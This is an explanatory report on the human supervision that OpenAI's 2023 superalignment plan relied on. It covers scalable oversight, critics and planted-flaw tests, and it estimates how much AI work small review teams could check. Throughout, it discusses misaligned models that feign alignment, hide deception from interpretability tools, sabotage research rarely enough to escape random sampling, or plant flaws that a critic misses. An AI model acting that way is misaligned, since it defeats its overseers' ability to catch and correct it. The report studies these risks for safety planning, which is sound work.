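# The human oversight that OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan depended on

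## The 2023 plan and its basic terms

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 5 July 2023 and dissolved the team behind it in May 2024. The programme aimed to find out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges. They wrote that they had no solution yet. They planned to build an AI system that could do most of the work of a human alignment researcher, and to have it work out the rest. People would still have to direct the system, judge its work and decide whether to trust it.

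Most of the public detail about the plan comes from two long podcast interviews that Leike gave in the summer of 2023, one to Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, and one to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over the four years. Leike explained that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order. The compute was for work on the problem and not only for his team, which then had about 20 people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to that share.

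Leike described the goal to Filan as the technical problem of aligning one AI system with one set of human values, leaving aside whose values those should be and how to stop people misusing the system. Success also required evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community, according to a footnote in the announcement.

### Alignment and the limits of human feedback

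Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which includes more than their literal instructions. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the forerunner of the 2023 plan, Leike and two colleagues counted truthfulness, fairness and safety among the things people want from a model even when they don't ask for them.

OpenAI's main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then use its scores to train the first model to give more of the kind of answer people liked. This worked better than Leike had expected. People preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, to a model 100 times larger without such training. The feedback took about 20,000 hours, roughly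 a year of full-time work for ten people.

RLHF depends on human raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike told Wiblin that they mostly could in 2023, because the tasks people gave ChatGPT were not very complex. This assumption fails on harder tasks. If a model writes a long program and the rater approves it without noticing a security hole, the training rewards the hole too. After many such rounds, the model may have learned to avoid only the mistakes that raters find, and its ratings would look the same as if it had learned to avoid all mistakes. Leike could not reliably reward correct answers about biology, which was his own weak spot, and any rater will sometimes reward a falsehood that he or she believes.

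The central premise of OpenAI's 2023 announcement was that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". OpenAI added in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too. Models might stop generalizing well from training to actual use, or they might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

### Building the first automated researcher

OpenAI called the intermediate goal a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike expected AI to take over one kind of task after another, starting with those it did well, until it was doing 99% or more of the work. He did not expect it to replace employees one by one. His team's job was to make such a model trustworthy, not to make it clever enough for research, which he thought other people would do whether or not OpenAI did. The team focused on trustworthiness because a model that does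 alignment research has an unusual opportunity to cause harm. It could recommend techniques that look sound but would give it or a later system more power once people adopted them.

The plan for this first system had three parts: a training method that would still work on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, a way to validate the result, and a stress test of the whole procedure.

For training, OpenAI relied first on scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to evaluate alone. The simplest version adds a critic, a model trained to point out flaws in another model's output. For example, one model writes some code, and the critic reports that the code fails when the input is empty. A person who would never have found that bug can check the claim in a minute and reject the code. That verdict then feeds into training as it does in RLHF,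 but it is better informed.

Leike argued that criticising code is easier than writing it, so people can train a model to be a critic with ordinary RLHF. The person and the critic together can then supervise a system on work that the person could not judge alone, and that system can help to supervise still harder work. This is the idea behind recursive reward modeling, the approach that OpenAI was mainly pursuing in 2022. Each step depends on the claim that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

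Filan pointed out that the ladder could go wrong if people reward critiques that merely sound right. They would get a critic that is good at sounding right, and would then use it to train the next one to be better at it. Leike agreed that this was a real concern and wanted to measure it. In one of his proposals, researchers plant known flaws in some pieces of work and train a model to sort the flawed versions from the clean ones. They then ask a critic built on the same base model to describe the flaws. If the sorter catches 90 flaws in 100 and the critic mentions only 60, the model has learned enough to detect at least 30 flaws that the critic didn't report to the person relying on it. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. He thought a small gap would be somewhat reassuring and a large one very worrying.

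However good the critics are, people will look at only a sample of what a busy system does. The training part of the plan therefore also included generalization, the question of how a model trained on supervised tasks behaves on unsupervised ones. Leike described a small experiment to Wiblin. Researchers label the questions that a small model answers correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". They train a large model on the answers to the easy questions only, then count how many hard ones it gets right. If researchers could make this work dependably, they could train a model to answer truthfully on questions where they are sure of the answer, such as 2+2, and then ask it whether a program contains a hidden flaw.

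A model that has done well in training may still be misaligned. Leike said that his team had to tell apart a system that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to, and that the two look exactly alike while people are watching. Validation methods are meant to do this by testing whether a model is aligned, using tests that researchers keep out of its training. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and, through interpretability, for signs of trouble inside the network. A model might pass every behavioural check and still show evidence of deception when researchers examine its internal activity with an interpretability tool. Leike warned against training such a model until the evidence disappears, since this would probably just make the tool useless.

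If the tool finds nothing, that is evidence of alignment only to the extent that it would have found something in a misaligned model. The last part of the plan was therefore to train misaligned models on purpose and check that OpenAI's methods caught them. To keep this safe, Leike suggested giving the models harmless secret goals, such as running a Python command that does nothing or getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Researchers could easily see whether a model had succeeded. If they had to give it many hints before its deception got past the checks, their ordinarily trained models were probably still some distance from that kind of deception.

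### From one system to its successor

Leike did not expect any of this to align a superintelligence directly. He told Wiblin that he did not know how to do that, and that the problem might be beyond any living human. He proposed solving a smaller problem repeatedly, a process called bootstrapping. People would first align a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers. That system would work out how to align a somewhat more capable model, and people would examine the result. The new model would then take over the research and work on aligning the next one. At each step, Leike required people to be confident that the new model was aligned enough for alignment research before they used it.

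Wiblin raised the possibility that the first system in the chain is misaligned and nobody notices, which would make everything built on its advice unsound. OpenAI had listed two related worries in 2022. AI assistance might amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it was not properly aligned. The second worry is more serious for this plan, because it would leave no safe model to start with.

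Other AI companies have had the same idea, and it has drawn sharper criticism. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies with such plans are admitting defeat, because they do not think they can solve the problem themselves and so plan to hand it to AI, which has never been done before. This description is close to what Leike himself said. It does not show that the plan must fail, since people often recognise good solutions they could not have found, but it does mean that the plan depends almost entirely on their ability to recognise them.

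### What was left for people to judge

The plan started from the limits of human supervision, yet it relied on people to judge the first automated researcher and approve each later handover. This is puzzling but not quite contradictory, because the first system was to be roughly human-level rather than superintelligent, and its judges would have critics and validation methods to help them. But "human-level" describes what one copy can do. Leike spoke of running millions of virtual researchers, and he told Filan that people would have no way to look at all of their work and give detailed feedback. Wiblin asked whether the project could fail just because there were too few people to check it, and Leike answered that the real way to scale was with AI. When Wiblin pressed him on a ratio of a million AI workers to one human, Leike replied that working out which of the AI's output was good was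 exactly the problem his team was trying to solve.

Supervisors are the people who direct, check or approve the automated researcher's work. Their judgements would vary greatly in scope. Confirming a bug that a critic has pointed out may take a minute. Deciding whether a research paper is sound takes much longer, and Leike noted that scientists have sometimes failed for decades to detect fake research. To decide whether to trust the system, or whether to hand its work to a successor, supervisors would have to weigh all the test results together, including the inconclusive ones.

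A developer's oversight capacity is the people, skill, tools and authority it can use to make these judgements and act on them.

In this report, "people" refers to the hours spent on oversight as well as the number of researchers. Twenty researchers who spend their weeks on their own experiments may provide less oversight than five who only review. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it expected its researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing research by AI systems and less producing their own.

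Extra reviewers help only if they can follow the work. Leike's colleagues had given AI assistance to people who could not code and asked them to find problems in code. Leike told Filan that these people "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". The shortage of skill is worse in alignment research, where few people can do the work, their time is expensive, and they disagree about what good work looks like.

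Tools such as critics and interpretability methods let a skilled person do more oversight. Many of these tools are AI systems or depend on them, so skilled people have to spend some of the time saved on finding out when the tools fail.

Authority is the power to act on a judgement, especially the power to refuse. Leike described to Filan the situation he most wanted to avoid. A company has a capable model that is probably aligned and would earn, say, a billion dollars a week if released. A few experts are still worried, so the company waits a week, and then another. The experts' further tests are inconclusive, and they ask for more time while the commercial pressure mounts. Leike wanted to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment. He told Wiblin that OpenAI held internal safety reviews before a release and that its nonprofit board had the last say, so the final decision would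 not be his. Better measurements might have settled the experts' doubts in his example, but until then someone needed the authority to hold the model back.

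## What the plan's authors said about the human supervisors

OpenAI's announcement gave no staffing figure, so the best evidence of how many people the plan assumed comes from Leike's two interviews. He told Filan that the team of about 20 might have 30 people by the end of 2023 and was unlikely to grow beyond 100 within the four years. The team would work beside the millions of virtual researchers, each equivalent to an OpenAI employee. He gave Wiblin a matching estimate of at least ten hires by the end of the year, and perhaps more in later years.

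### A small staff and a very large output

These figures cover the whole team. Leike didn't describe any job that consisted only of reviewing, and he expected both scientists and engineers to write code and run their own experiments, so the team might have had no full-time supervisors. People elsewhere in the company could have helped, since OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute. Leike thought more than 100 people outside his team were already working on the alignment of current models, but he didn't say that any of them would review the automated researcher's work.

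He did not regard the small staff as a temporary shortage. Adding AI researchers was easier than hiring people, he told Filan, because OpenAI only had to buy more GPUs, the chips that run the models. He was willing to make the automated researcher less capable if that made it easier to trust. A company selling a chatbot could hardly do the same, because its customers would go elsewhere. But OpenAI's only real alternative to an inefficient automated researcher was to hire more people, which in his view "doesn't scale that well".

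Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. His reason was that this would multiply the amount of research done, by a factor he put loosely at anything from 10 to 1,000. If people do only one task in every 100, the same staff can complete 100 times as many tasks, and at 99.9% they can complete 1,000 times as many. These figures assume that delegated tasks take up none of people's time. If each task would take a person an hour, and someone spends six minutes checking each one that AI has done, the hundredfold gain shrinks to about ninefold. Leike did not say whether he counted checking among the tasks to be handed over.

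Much of alignment research is ordinary machine learning, such as writing code for experiments, running them and looking at the results. Leike expected the rest of the industry to automate that work. His team would concentrate on automating the decisions particular to alignment, from which research direction to choose to which script to run next. These included which experiment would improve scalable oversight and what to do after finishing a paper.

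When Filan asked whether OpenAI would still have a human alignment team by then, Leike said that people would do whatever work was left. He also wanted some of them to keep trying to understand, at a high level, what the AI was doing, even long after they could no longer understand all of it. He thought people should always stay in the loop in some way.

This matches what OpenAI expected in 2022. It thought people would move from producing research to reviewing it, because it considered reviewing much easier. It hoped to hand its models almost all of the intellectual work, but people would still work with the AI systems to make the next systems better aligned.

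Leike called the first, roughly human-level system a "minimal viable product for alignment". He told Filan that aiming only for this had made him more optimistic, because it made success easier to achieve. It also made the human supervisors' task less demanding, since they would have to judge systems of roughly their own ability, although an enormous number of them.

Leike said that his team still had to figure out how a few dozen people would organise that many AI agents. Wiblin suggested a pyramid, in which one person supervises a team of agents who each supervise more agents below them. Leike doubted that the structure would look like this. He said that human organisations are built around how people work together, whereas AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He preferred to divide the work by task but offered no other structure.

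### Skills for building and skills for judging

The superalignment team hired people for their skill in machine learning. OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited applications from people who had succeeded in that field but had never worked on alignment. Leike told Wiblin that applicants needed neither alignment experience nor a PhD, even for the research scientist jobs. He thought newcomers might have an advantage because they would see the problems afresh.

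Applicants to the superalignment team had to be very good at coding and machine learning and care about the alignment problem. They had to understand how language models work and be able to build and debug experiments. A good candidate for an engineering job might have left another technical field and spent six months reimplementing machine learning papers, and could learn about alignment after joining. Applicants went through a technical screening and an introductory chat, then two to four interviews on coding or machine learning and one on whether they would fit the team's culture.

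Leike didn't mention testing whether candidates could judge other people's research, for example by asking them to find the error in a paper, though the machine learning interviews may have included such a test. He did want people who think critically and ask important questions. He also wanted them to feel safe criticising the team's whole approach, and a willingness to criticise is useful in a supervisor.

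There were good reasons for these criteria. Leike wrote in a March 2022 post (discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*) that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time much as machine learning researchers do. A supervisor who has never debugged a training run is also unlikely to notice that an exciting result came from a bug.

But these were criteria for building the automated researcher, and the people who built it would not necessarily be the best people to supervise it. If the industry automated ordinary machine learning work first, as Leike expected, people would be left to decide what is worth studying and whether an answer is any good, and he had not required experience in doing either. In the same 2022 post, he wrote that AI might already be automating machine learning research by the time it contributed much to alignment.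 He was worried that AI progress would outrun alignment, but this automation would also change which skills people needed.

Experience in alignment would not have settled those questions either. Filan asked how OpenAI could train a model to do good alignment research when so few people agreed on what that was. Leike answered that the lack of agreement showed how hard the problem was and how immature the field was. He had considered asking alignment researchers to label examples of good and bad work, but they were few, expensive and divided, and they might also be wrong. This is a strong reason not to treat any one expert's verdict as the truth, but a weaker reason to do without experts, because somebody still has to understand the disagreement.

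Leike concluded from the experiment with people who could not code that supervisors needed some knowledge of the task they were overseeing. He did not say how much knowledge alignment research would require.

He also said that the people who stayed in the loop later might not be the current team, and might need "a very different skillset than we have right now". He did not describe that skillset, but he and OpenAI mentioned a few kinds of expertise that could have been part of it.

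Leike wanted more people to attempt mathematical work on alignment theory. He said that even if they made no progress, they would at least be good at evaluating an automated researcher that tried the same thing. OpenAI also needed expertise in its validation methods. In 2022 it admitted that it was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, which concerns whether a model behaves well under unusual or hostile conditions. In 2023 it chose these two areas as its means of validating the automated researcher, so it had to build up expertise in them before it could trust its own tests.

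The human supervisors may also have needed management skills. Leike told Wiblin that a research manager's job included breaking a vague question down into things people could do. He feared that better researchers might tend to be worse managers. Directing a large AI workforce is probably more like managing research than running experiments, although Leike did not make that comparison.

### Five kinds of judgement

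Leike and OpenAI described the supervisors' judgements in passing, some in detail and others in a phrase or two. The table brings them together.

| What people had to judge | Who was to judge it | What help they would have |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, such as a program or one step in a proof | Human raters | Critics and other AI assistants |
| Research directions | A person who compares the proposal with his or her own ideas | AI assistance; the opinions of outside researchers on published results |
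| A sample of work that nobody has reviewed | People who look at each item with a small probability | AI critics; automated monitoring; research on how models generalize |
| Validation results | The alignment team, then outside experts and auditors | Interpretability tools, deliberately misaligned models, and comparison of models trained in different ways |
| Whether to trust the system and hand work over to it | "We", in Leike's words; for a release, OpenAI's internal reviewers and its board | All the evidence above, and independent assessments |

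Evaluating single outputs is the most familiar part of the oversight, because people already rated them for RLHF. But OpenAI had found that people took a long time to evaluate a summary of a book they didn't know. It also gave a large codebase and a scientific paper as examples of work in which a person would struggle to find all the flaws.

A research direction is harder to judge because nobody can point to the line where it goes wrong. Leike told Filan that the automated researcher would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and piece the results together. Filan objected that even this small task requires keeping the whole project in mind, because the best next experiment is the one that does most to solve superalignment within four years. Leike replied that people could put the larger goal into the instructions.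 He said they would not have to wait years to see whether the project succeeded before training the system, because a person could immediately rate a suggestion by whether it looked better than anything they could have thought of.

This makes the training practical, but it moves the hardest part of the problem to the rater. The model earns its reward by proposing research that the rater expects to work out, even if the rater is wrong. In 2022 OpenAI had wanted its methods to cope with very creative solutions, like the move that surprised expert commentators when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. A rater with ordinary expertise might give such a move a low score, and might approve a bad idea that looks original. AI assistance could help with both mistakes, provided the assistant can predict better than the rater which ideas will work.

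Leike's remarks about how much of the work people would look at seem to conflict. He told Wiblin that his team would be "very in the loop and looking at all of the results", but he told Filan that they could instead give every piece of work a small, independent chance of being examined. Both can be true if AI condenses a large amount of work into a few results and people read all of those. People would then depend on whatever selects and summarises the results. Leike counted the choice of which results to look at as part of the problem.

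Random checks are good at measuring ordinary mistakes. If reviewers read one item in 1,000 and find errors in 5% of those, they can expect a similar rate in the rest. Random checks are much worse at catching a rare act of sabotage, since reviewers would miss a single bad item 999 times in 1,000. The error estimate also depends on the unread work being the same kind as the work they read. Leike's original idea had been to keep the two alike. By 2023 he hoped to learn enough about generalization to say something about unread work of a different kind too.

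For validation, Leike suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another with generalization methods, then comparing their answers. If one model labels a program safe and the other flags a hidden flaw, people know where to look, but they still have to find out which model is right. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because both models might be right or both might have the same fault.

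The plan depended most on the last judgement in the table, and Leike was least specific about who would make it. The internal reviews and board vote he described to Wiblin concerned the release of a model, but an automated alignment researcher would start work inside the company, perhaps long before any release or without one. Leike knew that a model could cause problems there, and he said that safety reviews should begin before a training run does. The board was in charge of everything OpenAI did, so it could presumably have stopped an internal handover. Leike did not say who would ask the board to decide, or who would approve the handover if nobody asked.

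### Auditors and the scientific community

Leike wanted independent auditors to assess OpenAI's techniques, the evidence that its models were aligned, and the models' dangerous capabilities. He told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of the company. His team might help the auditors by developing tools for them, such as interpretability methods.

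The scientific community had a wider role. Leike had written on Twitter that success would mean scientists agreed alignment was solved. He told Wiblin there would be a "mountain of empirical evidence" that included everything his team had tried, with the data and code open to inspection. He also expected to publish results along the way and ask other researchers whether OpenAI should act on them. In 2022, OpenAI had planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful for their work, which would have let them examine it directly.

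All this would have added a good deal of judgement to that of a team of 20 or 30, from people with less reason to approve. But those people would have come from the same small and divided field. Leike did not say how many scientists would have to agree, or what OpenAI would do if only half were convinced. Such a split seems likely, given what he said about disagreements among alignment researchers.

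Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether OpenAI would commit to not deploying systems above some level of capability unless there was a broad scientific consensus that alignment was solved for them. Leike did not make that commitment. He predicted that OpenAI would have to convince the scientific community in the end, because he didn't think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous.

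Leike's proposals gave auditors and scientists no power to stop a handover. He hoped that governments would get involved, and thought the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, but he left that to others. If the four years ended without a solution and dangerous systems were close, he wanted OpenAI to show its evidence honestly and the leading AI companies to work out together what to do, which might include slowing down. OpenAI was milder in the footnote about convincing the community, where it said it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately" if it could not reach a very high level of confidence.

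### No ratio, training programme or test of competence

OpenAI's two documents and Leike's two interviews do not give a ratio of supervisors to AI workers that OpenAI considered safe. The figure of a million to one was Wiblin's, and Leike did not say whether people could manage it. He also did not say how many hours of review were needed or what share of the work people had to read. OpenAI may have had such figures internally, but a team still looking for a workable method of oversight would have had trouble calculating them.

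Leike described no training for supervisors either, apart from what new staff would learn about alignment on the job. They would have had some time to learn, since he told Filan that he wanted the automated researcher to be mostly finished after three years, in mid-2026. Practice would have been harder to arrange because no such system existed yet. The team had tried hard to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help with its research, but had not found it very useful.

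OpenAI could have built a test from the planted flaws that Leike wanted to use to measure critics. In another trial he described to Filan, researchers show a person either the original work or the flawed version, chosen at random, and ask whether anything is wrong. Some people get AI assistance and others don't, and the researchers compare how often each group finds the flaw. Leike wanted to use these trials to learn which kinds of assistance work best.

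The same results would also show which people find the flaws and which people report flaws in sound work. OpenAI could have used them to choose its supervisors, or to find out when a task was too hard for a supervisor, though Leike did not propose this. The method would have worked best for single outputs, where someone can plant an error. OpenAI would have learned much less from it about who could pick a good research direction, or who could decide from inconclusive safety tests whether to hand over the work.

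## How much work each supervisor would have to cover

Leike's figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much AI work each supervisor would have had to cover. The calculation below is this report's own and uses illustrative inputs, several of which are guesses.

### One hour of review for every thousand hours of work

When Filan asked how fast AI might begin to improve itself, Leike said that if progress became very fast, a good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

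If this means 2,000 researcher-years a week, and a researcher-year is 2,000 hours, the system would do 4 million hours of work a week, as much as 100,000 people working 40 hours each. This is a modest reading of Leike's hopes, because a million virtual employees would do ten times as much.

Leike thought his team was unlikely to grow beyond 100 people. If all 100 did nothing but review for 40 hours a week, they would supply 4,000 hours of review, or one hour for every 1,000 hours of AI work. The 20 or so people he had in 2023 would supply 800 hours, or one for every 5,000. Both figures overstate the time available for review, since he expected his staff to run experiments of their own.

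At a thousand to one, supervisors who tried to look at everything would have 3.6 seconds for each hour of work, or two hours for each researcher-year. Two hours might be enough to read one paper carefully, but not to rerun its experiments. With 20 supervisors, they would have 24 minutes for each researcher-year.

Other developers have since imagined similar ratios. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a future in which a 100-person company does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, while people still set the research directions and judge the results. The larger figure gives the same ratio of a thousand to one.

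### Why review limits the speed-up

Leike's hope of getting 100 or 1,000 times as much research, by automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, rests on a simple formula. If AI does a share f of the work and people do the rest, the same staff can produce more by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

This is the upper limit in Amdahl's law, a rule about computer programs that run partly on many processors at once and partly on one. However many processors an engineer adds, the program takes at least as long as the part that runs on one.

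The formula holds only if the remaining human work does not grow with the amount that AI produces, and review does grow. Let c be the time a person spends checking a task, as a share of the time the task would have taken a person to do. The factor becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + c × f)

Suppose c is 5%. Automating 99% of the work then gives a factor of about 17 instead of 100, and automating 99.9% gives about 20 instead of 1,000. Even complete automation would give only 20. To reach 1,000, people would have to reduce their checking to about a thousandth of the work or leave most of it unread.

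Better AI should need less checking, so c would fall over time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that this reduces the amount of review without changing how review grows with the amount of work. An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. To keep every stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person must check it every 22 steps. If the system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a person must check it every 223 steps. The better system needs about a tenth as many checks for the same work, but if it does ten times as much work, the supervisor has about as many checks to do as before.

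Liang concedes that this result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that each decision takes a person a certain amount of effort. The result fails where one instruction settles many later decisions, where the AI system learns as it goes, or where a machine can do the checking. The last exception matters for alignment research, because much of it is code. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) recommends using AI to run a paper's code and repeat its experiments with different random seeds. Such checks would take little human time per paper, but they would not settle whether the experiment was worth running or whether its result would hold for a more capable model.

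The human share of the work may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which only people can do some research tasks, and the share of such tasks falls as the technology improves. That is a good reason not to treat f as fixed. But Leike's supervisors were going to review the work because they did not yet know whether to trust the system, not only because AI couldn't review it. If a more capable system could do the reviewing too, they would need a reason to trust its reviews.

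### What a random sample would find

The 100 supervisors cannot check all 4 million hours of work, but they could check a random sample, as Leike suggested. If the week's work is split into 100,000 pieces of 40 hours each, and checking takes 5% of the time the work took, each piece takes two hours to check. The supervisors can then check 2,000 pieces, or 2% of the total.

The 5% is the least certain of these inputs. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns against treating the gap between producing and checking as a fixed ratio. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For these scientists, checking took more than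 5% of the time the original task required if AI saved more than a fifth of that time.

If a supervisor who reads a flawed piece notices the flaw half the time, the supervisors have a 1% chance of finding a given decisive flaw, such as an error in the test that will determine whether people hand the research over to the next system. This is the 2% chance that anyone reads the piece multiplied by the 50% chance that the reader notices the flaw.

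Common flaws are easier to catch. If 300 pieces each contain a flaw, and supervisors have an independent 1% chance of finding each one, the probability that they miss all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That leaves a 95% chance of finding at least one. On average they will find three, which is enough to show that something is wrong and to start looking for more flaws of the same kind.

The 95% figure depends heavily on each flaw being caught or missed independently of the others. Suppose all 300 flaws are of one kind, such as the same statistical mistake, and there is a 50% chance that the supervisors know how to recognise it. If they don't, they could read all 300 flawed pieces and find nothing. Their chance of finding at least one flaw falls to about 50%, and a larger sample would hardly improve it.

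The supervisors could also read more pieces less closely. Achim separates the depth of a review from the time it takes, and whether this is worthwhile depends on both. If supervisors spend 1% of the original time on each piece instead of 5%, they can cover 10% of the work. They will catch more flaws overall as long as they still notice more than a tenth of the flaws in the work they read. They might do so for typing errors in formulas, but a quick reading could easily be worthless for finding flaws in the design of an experiment.

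### Letting a critic choose what people read

Leike also expected critics and other automated tools to examine the work, and they could help in two ways.

A critic can point out flaws in the pieces people already read. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI's early critics helped people find 50% more flaws in a summarisation task. The same improvement here would raise the share of flaws that supervisors notice from 50% to 75%, and their chance of finding the decisive flaw from 1% to 1.5%. Even perfect readers would have only a 2% chance, because they would leave 98% of the work unread.

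The critic can do much more by choosing which pieces people read. Suppose it examines all 100,000 pieces and flags 2,000 that contain 80% of the flaws. If the supervisors read only the flagged pieces and still notice half the flaws in them, their chance of finding the decisive flaw is 80% × 50%, or 40%. That is 40 times their chance without the critic's selection, for the same hours of work. If critics this good are possible, Leike was right that AI was the way to scale oversight.

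The result then depends on the critic catching 80% of the flaws, and the supervisors cannot learn that rate from the flaws they find. If they find 120 flaws in the flagged pieces, those pieces probably contain about 240. But the critic may have caught those 240 out of a total of 300 flaws or out of 3,000.

To find out, they have to read some of the work that the critic passed. Suppose they spend a tenth of their time on this and read 200 pieces a week. If the critic is as good as they hope, and only 60 flaws remain in the 98,000 pieces it passed, they will notice one about every 16 weeks. If it is much worse and 180 flaws remain, they will notice one about every five weeks. They would need many months to tell which kind of critic they have, and by then the system would have done tens of thousands more researcher-years of work.

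Planted flaws would give a faster answer. If researchers plant 100 flaws and the critic flags 80 of them, its true detection rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%, but the rate could differ for other kinds. Leike told Filan that AI systems should plant the flaws, because theirs would be closer to the ones AI systems really make. This makes sense for unintentional mistakes, but a misaligned model could choose flaws that the critic is likely to miss.

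Supervisors therefore need to know how many flaws the critic misses, which kinds it misses, and whether it shares blind spots or aims with the model whose work it checks. If it never flags a certain kind of flaw and people read only what it flags, their chance of finding that flaw falls from the 1% they had with random checks to zero. Using a tenth of their time to read unflagged work raises this chance to 0.1%, but lowers their chance of finding an ordinary flaw from 40% to 36%.

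Leike's discriminator-critique gap was a partial answer. He told Filan that if a model planted a hidden flaw, a copy of that model would presumably be able to recognise it, so a small gap would be some evidence that the critic isn't hiding such flaws. This assumes that training the discriminator brings out what the model can detect, which Leike thought there was good reason to believe.

False alarms also take up supervisors' time. If the critic has to flag 10% of the work to include 80% of the flaws, the supervisors can read only a fifth of what it flags, and their chance of finding the decisive flaw drops to 8%. That chance would be somewhat higher if the critic named a specific fault in each piece, since confirming a fault takes less time than searching for one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) states that, in general, faster review helps only if the human effort spent on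 verification, disagreements and oversight does not grow just as fast.

### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The table changes one input at a time. The starting case has 100 supervisors, 4 million hours of AI work, checks that take 5% of the original time, and supervisors who notice half the flaws they see. In the rows with a critic, supervisors read only the 2% of the work that the critic flags.

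| Change to the starting case | Work that people check | Chance of finding one particular flaw | Chance of finding at least one of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| 20 supervisors | 0.4% | 0.2% | 45% |
| Ten times as much AI work | 0.2% | 0.1% | 26% |
| Checks take 20% of the original time | 0.5% | 0.25% | 53% |
| Checks take 1% of the original time | 10% | 5% | Over 99% |
| Supervisors notice every flaw they see | 2% | 2% | Over 99% |
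| Critic's flags include 80% of flaws | 2% | 40% | Over 99% |
| Critic's flags include 20% of flaws | 2% | 10% | Over 99% |
| Critic flags none of these flaws | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Without a critic, the chance of finding one particular flaw is at most 5%. Common flaws are much easier to detect in all of these cases, although if there are few supervisors or checks are slow, they may miss even a flaw that occurs 300 times. The row with ten times as much AI work slightly understates how well sampling would work, because more work would probably contain more flaws. With 3,000 flaws, the chance of finding at least one would return to 95%.

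Hiring more supervisors would not solve the problem. If checking work takes 5% as long as doing it, OpenAI would need 5,000 supervisors to check all 4 million hours, 50 times the largest team Leike expected. A team of 100 could check everything only if the system did no more than 80,000 hours of work a week. That is still as much as 2,000 people do. A developer willing to go more slowly could therefore have a very productive automated researcher and read all of its work, but the developer would have to give up most of the speed that Leike wanted for keeping pace with rapid AI progress.

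The critic's benefit is much less certain. It ranges from a fortyfold improvement to a result worse than random checks, depending on a number that supervisors would find hard to measure.

The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every hour of AI work needs the same amount of checking. Much research consists of searching for something that works. A system might spend 10,000 hours on failed attempts at a proof and then find one that a mathematician can check in two days, or 0.16% of the time the system spent. The failed attempts would need little review. If all the work were like this, 100 supervisors could check more than half of it. Their workload therefore depends on how much of alignment research is as easy to check as a proof, and how much is harder to check, like the choice of a research direction.

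## Whether judging alignment research is easier than doing it

A small group can supervise a very productive AI system only if judging its research takes much less effort than doing it. Leike told Filan that it is "fundamentally easier to evaluate alignment research than it is to do it", though he did not claim that evaluating it is easy.

### Leike's case for a small group of judges

His example was a paper with a good idea, good experiments and good results. A researcher may recognise its quality in an afternoon, even if writing it would have taken months.

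Recursive reward modeling relies on the same reasoning. An assistant that helps a person evaluate research has an easier task than the system doing the research, and it has the person to work with, so people should be able to align the assistant first. The method can keep working on harder research only if judging the research is easier than doing it at every step, including steps where people have no experience of either.

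The critic's help is also limited to the bugs it reports. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike repeated that a person can confirm a reported bug much more easily than find it. But if the critic reports no bugs, the person must either trust the critic or search the code alone.

Leike conceded that people are notoriously bad at finding bugs in code. This is consistent with his claim that judging work takes less effort than doing it, but the plan also needed those judgements to be correct.

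Leike drew a similar distinction in the comments under *Alignment MVP*, his 2022 post on building a first system just good enough to help with further alignment research. A strong version of the claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones unaided, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, ordinary RLHF would be enough to train the first system. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, although he did not rule it out for the earliest useful systems. He was more optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

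He also pointed out that accepting a bad proposal does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. A strict reviewer who accepts one of those 10 and rejects everything else has succeeded, because the system can always write more. A reviewer who accepts all 10 and 5% of the other 990 ends up with about 60 proposals, five in six of which would fail.

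### The debate under Leike's 2022 post

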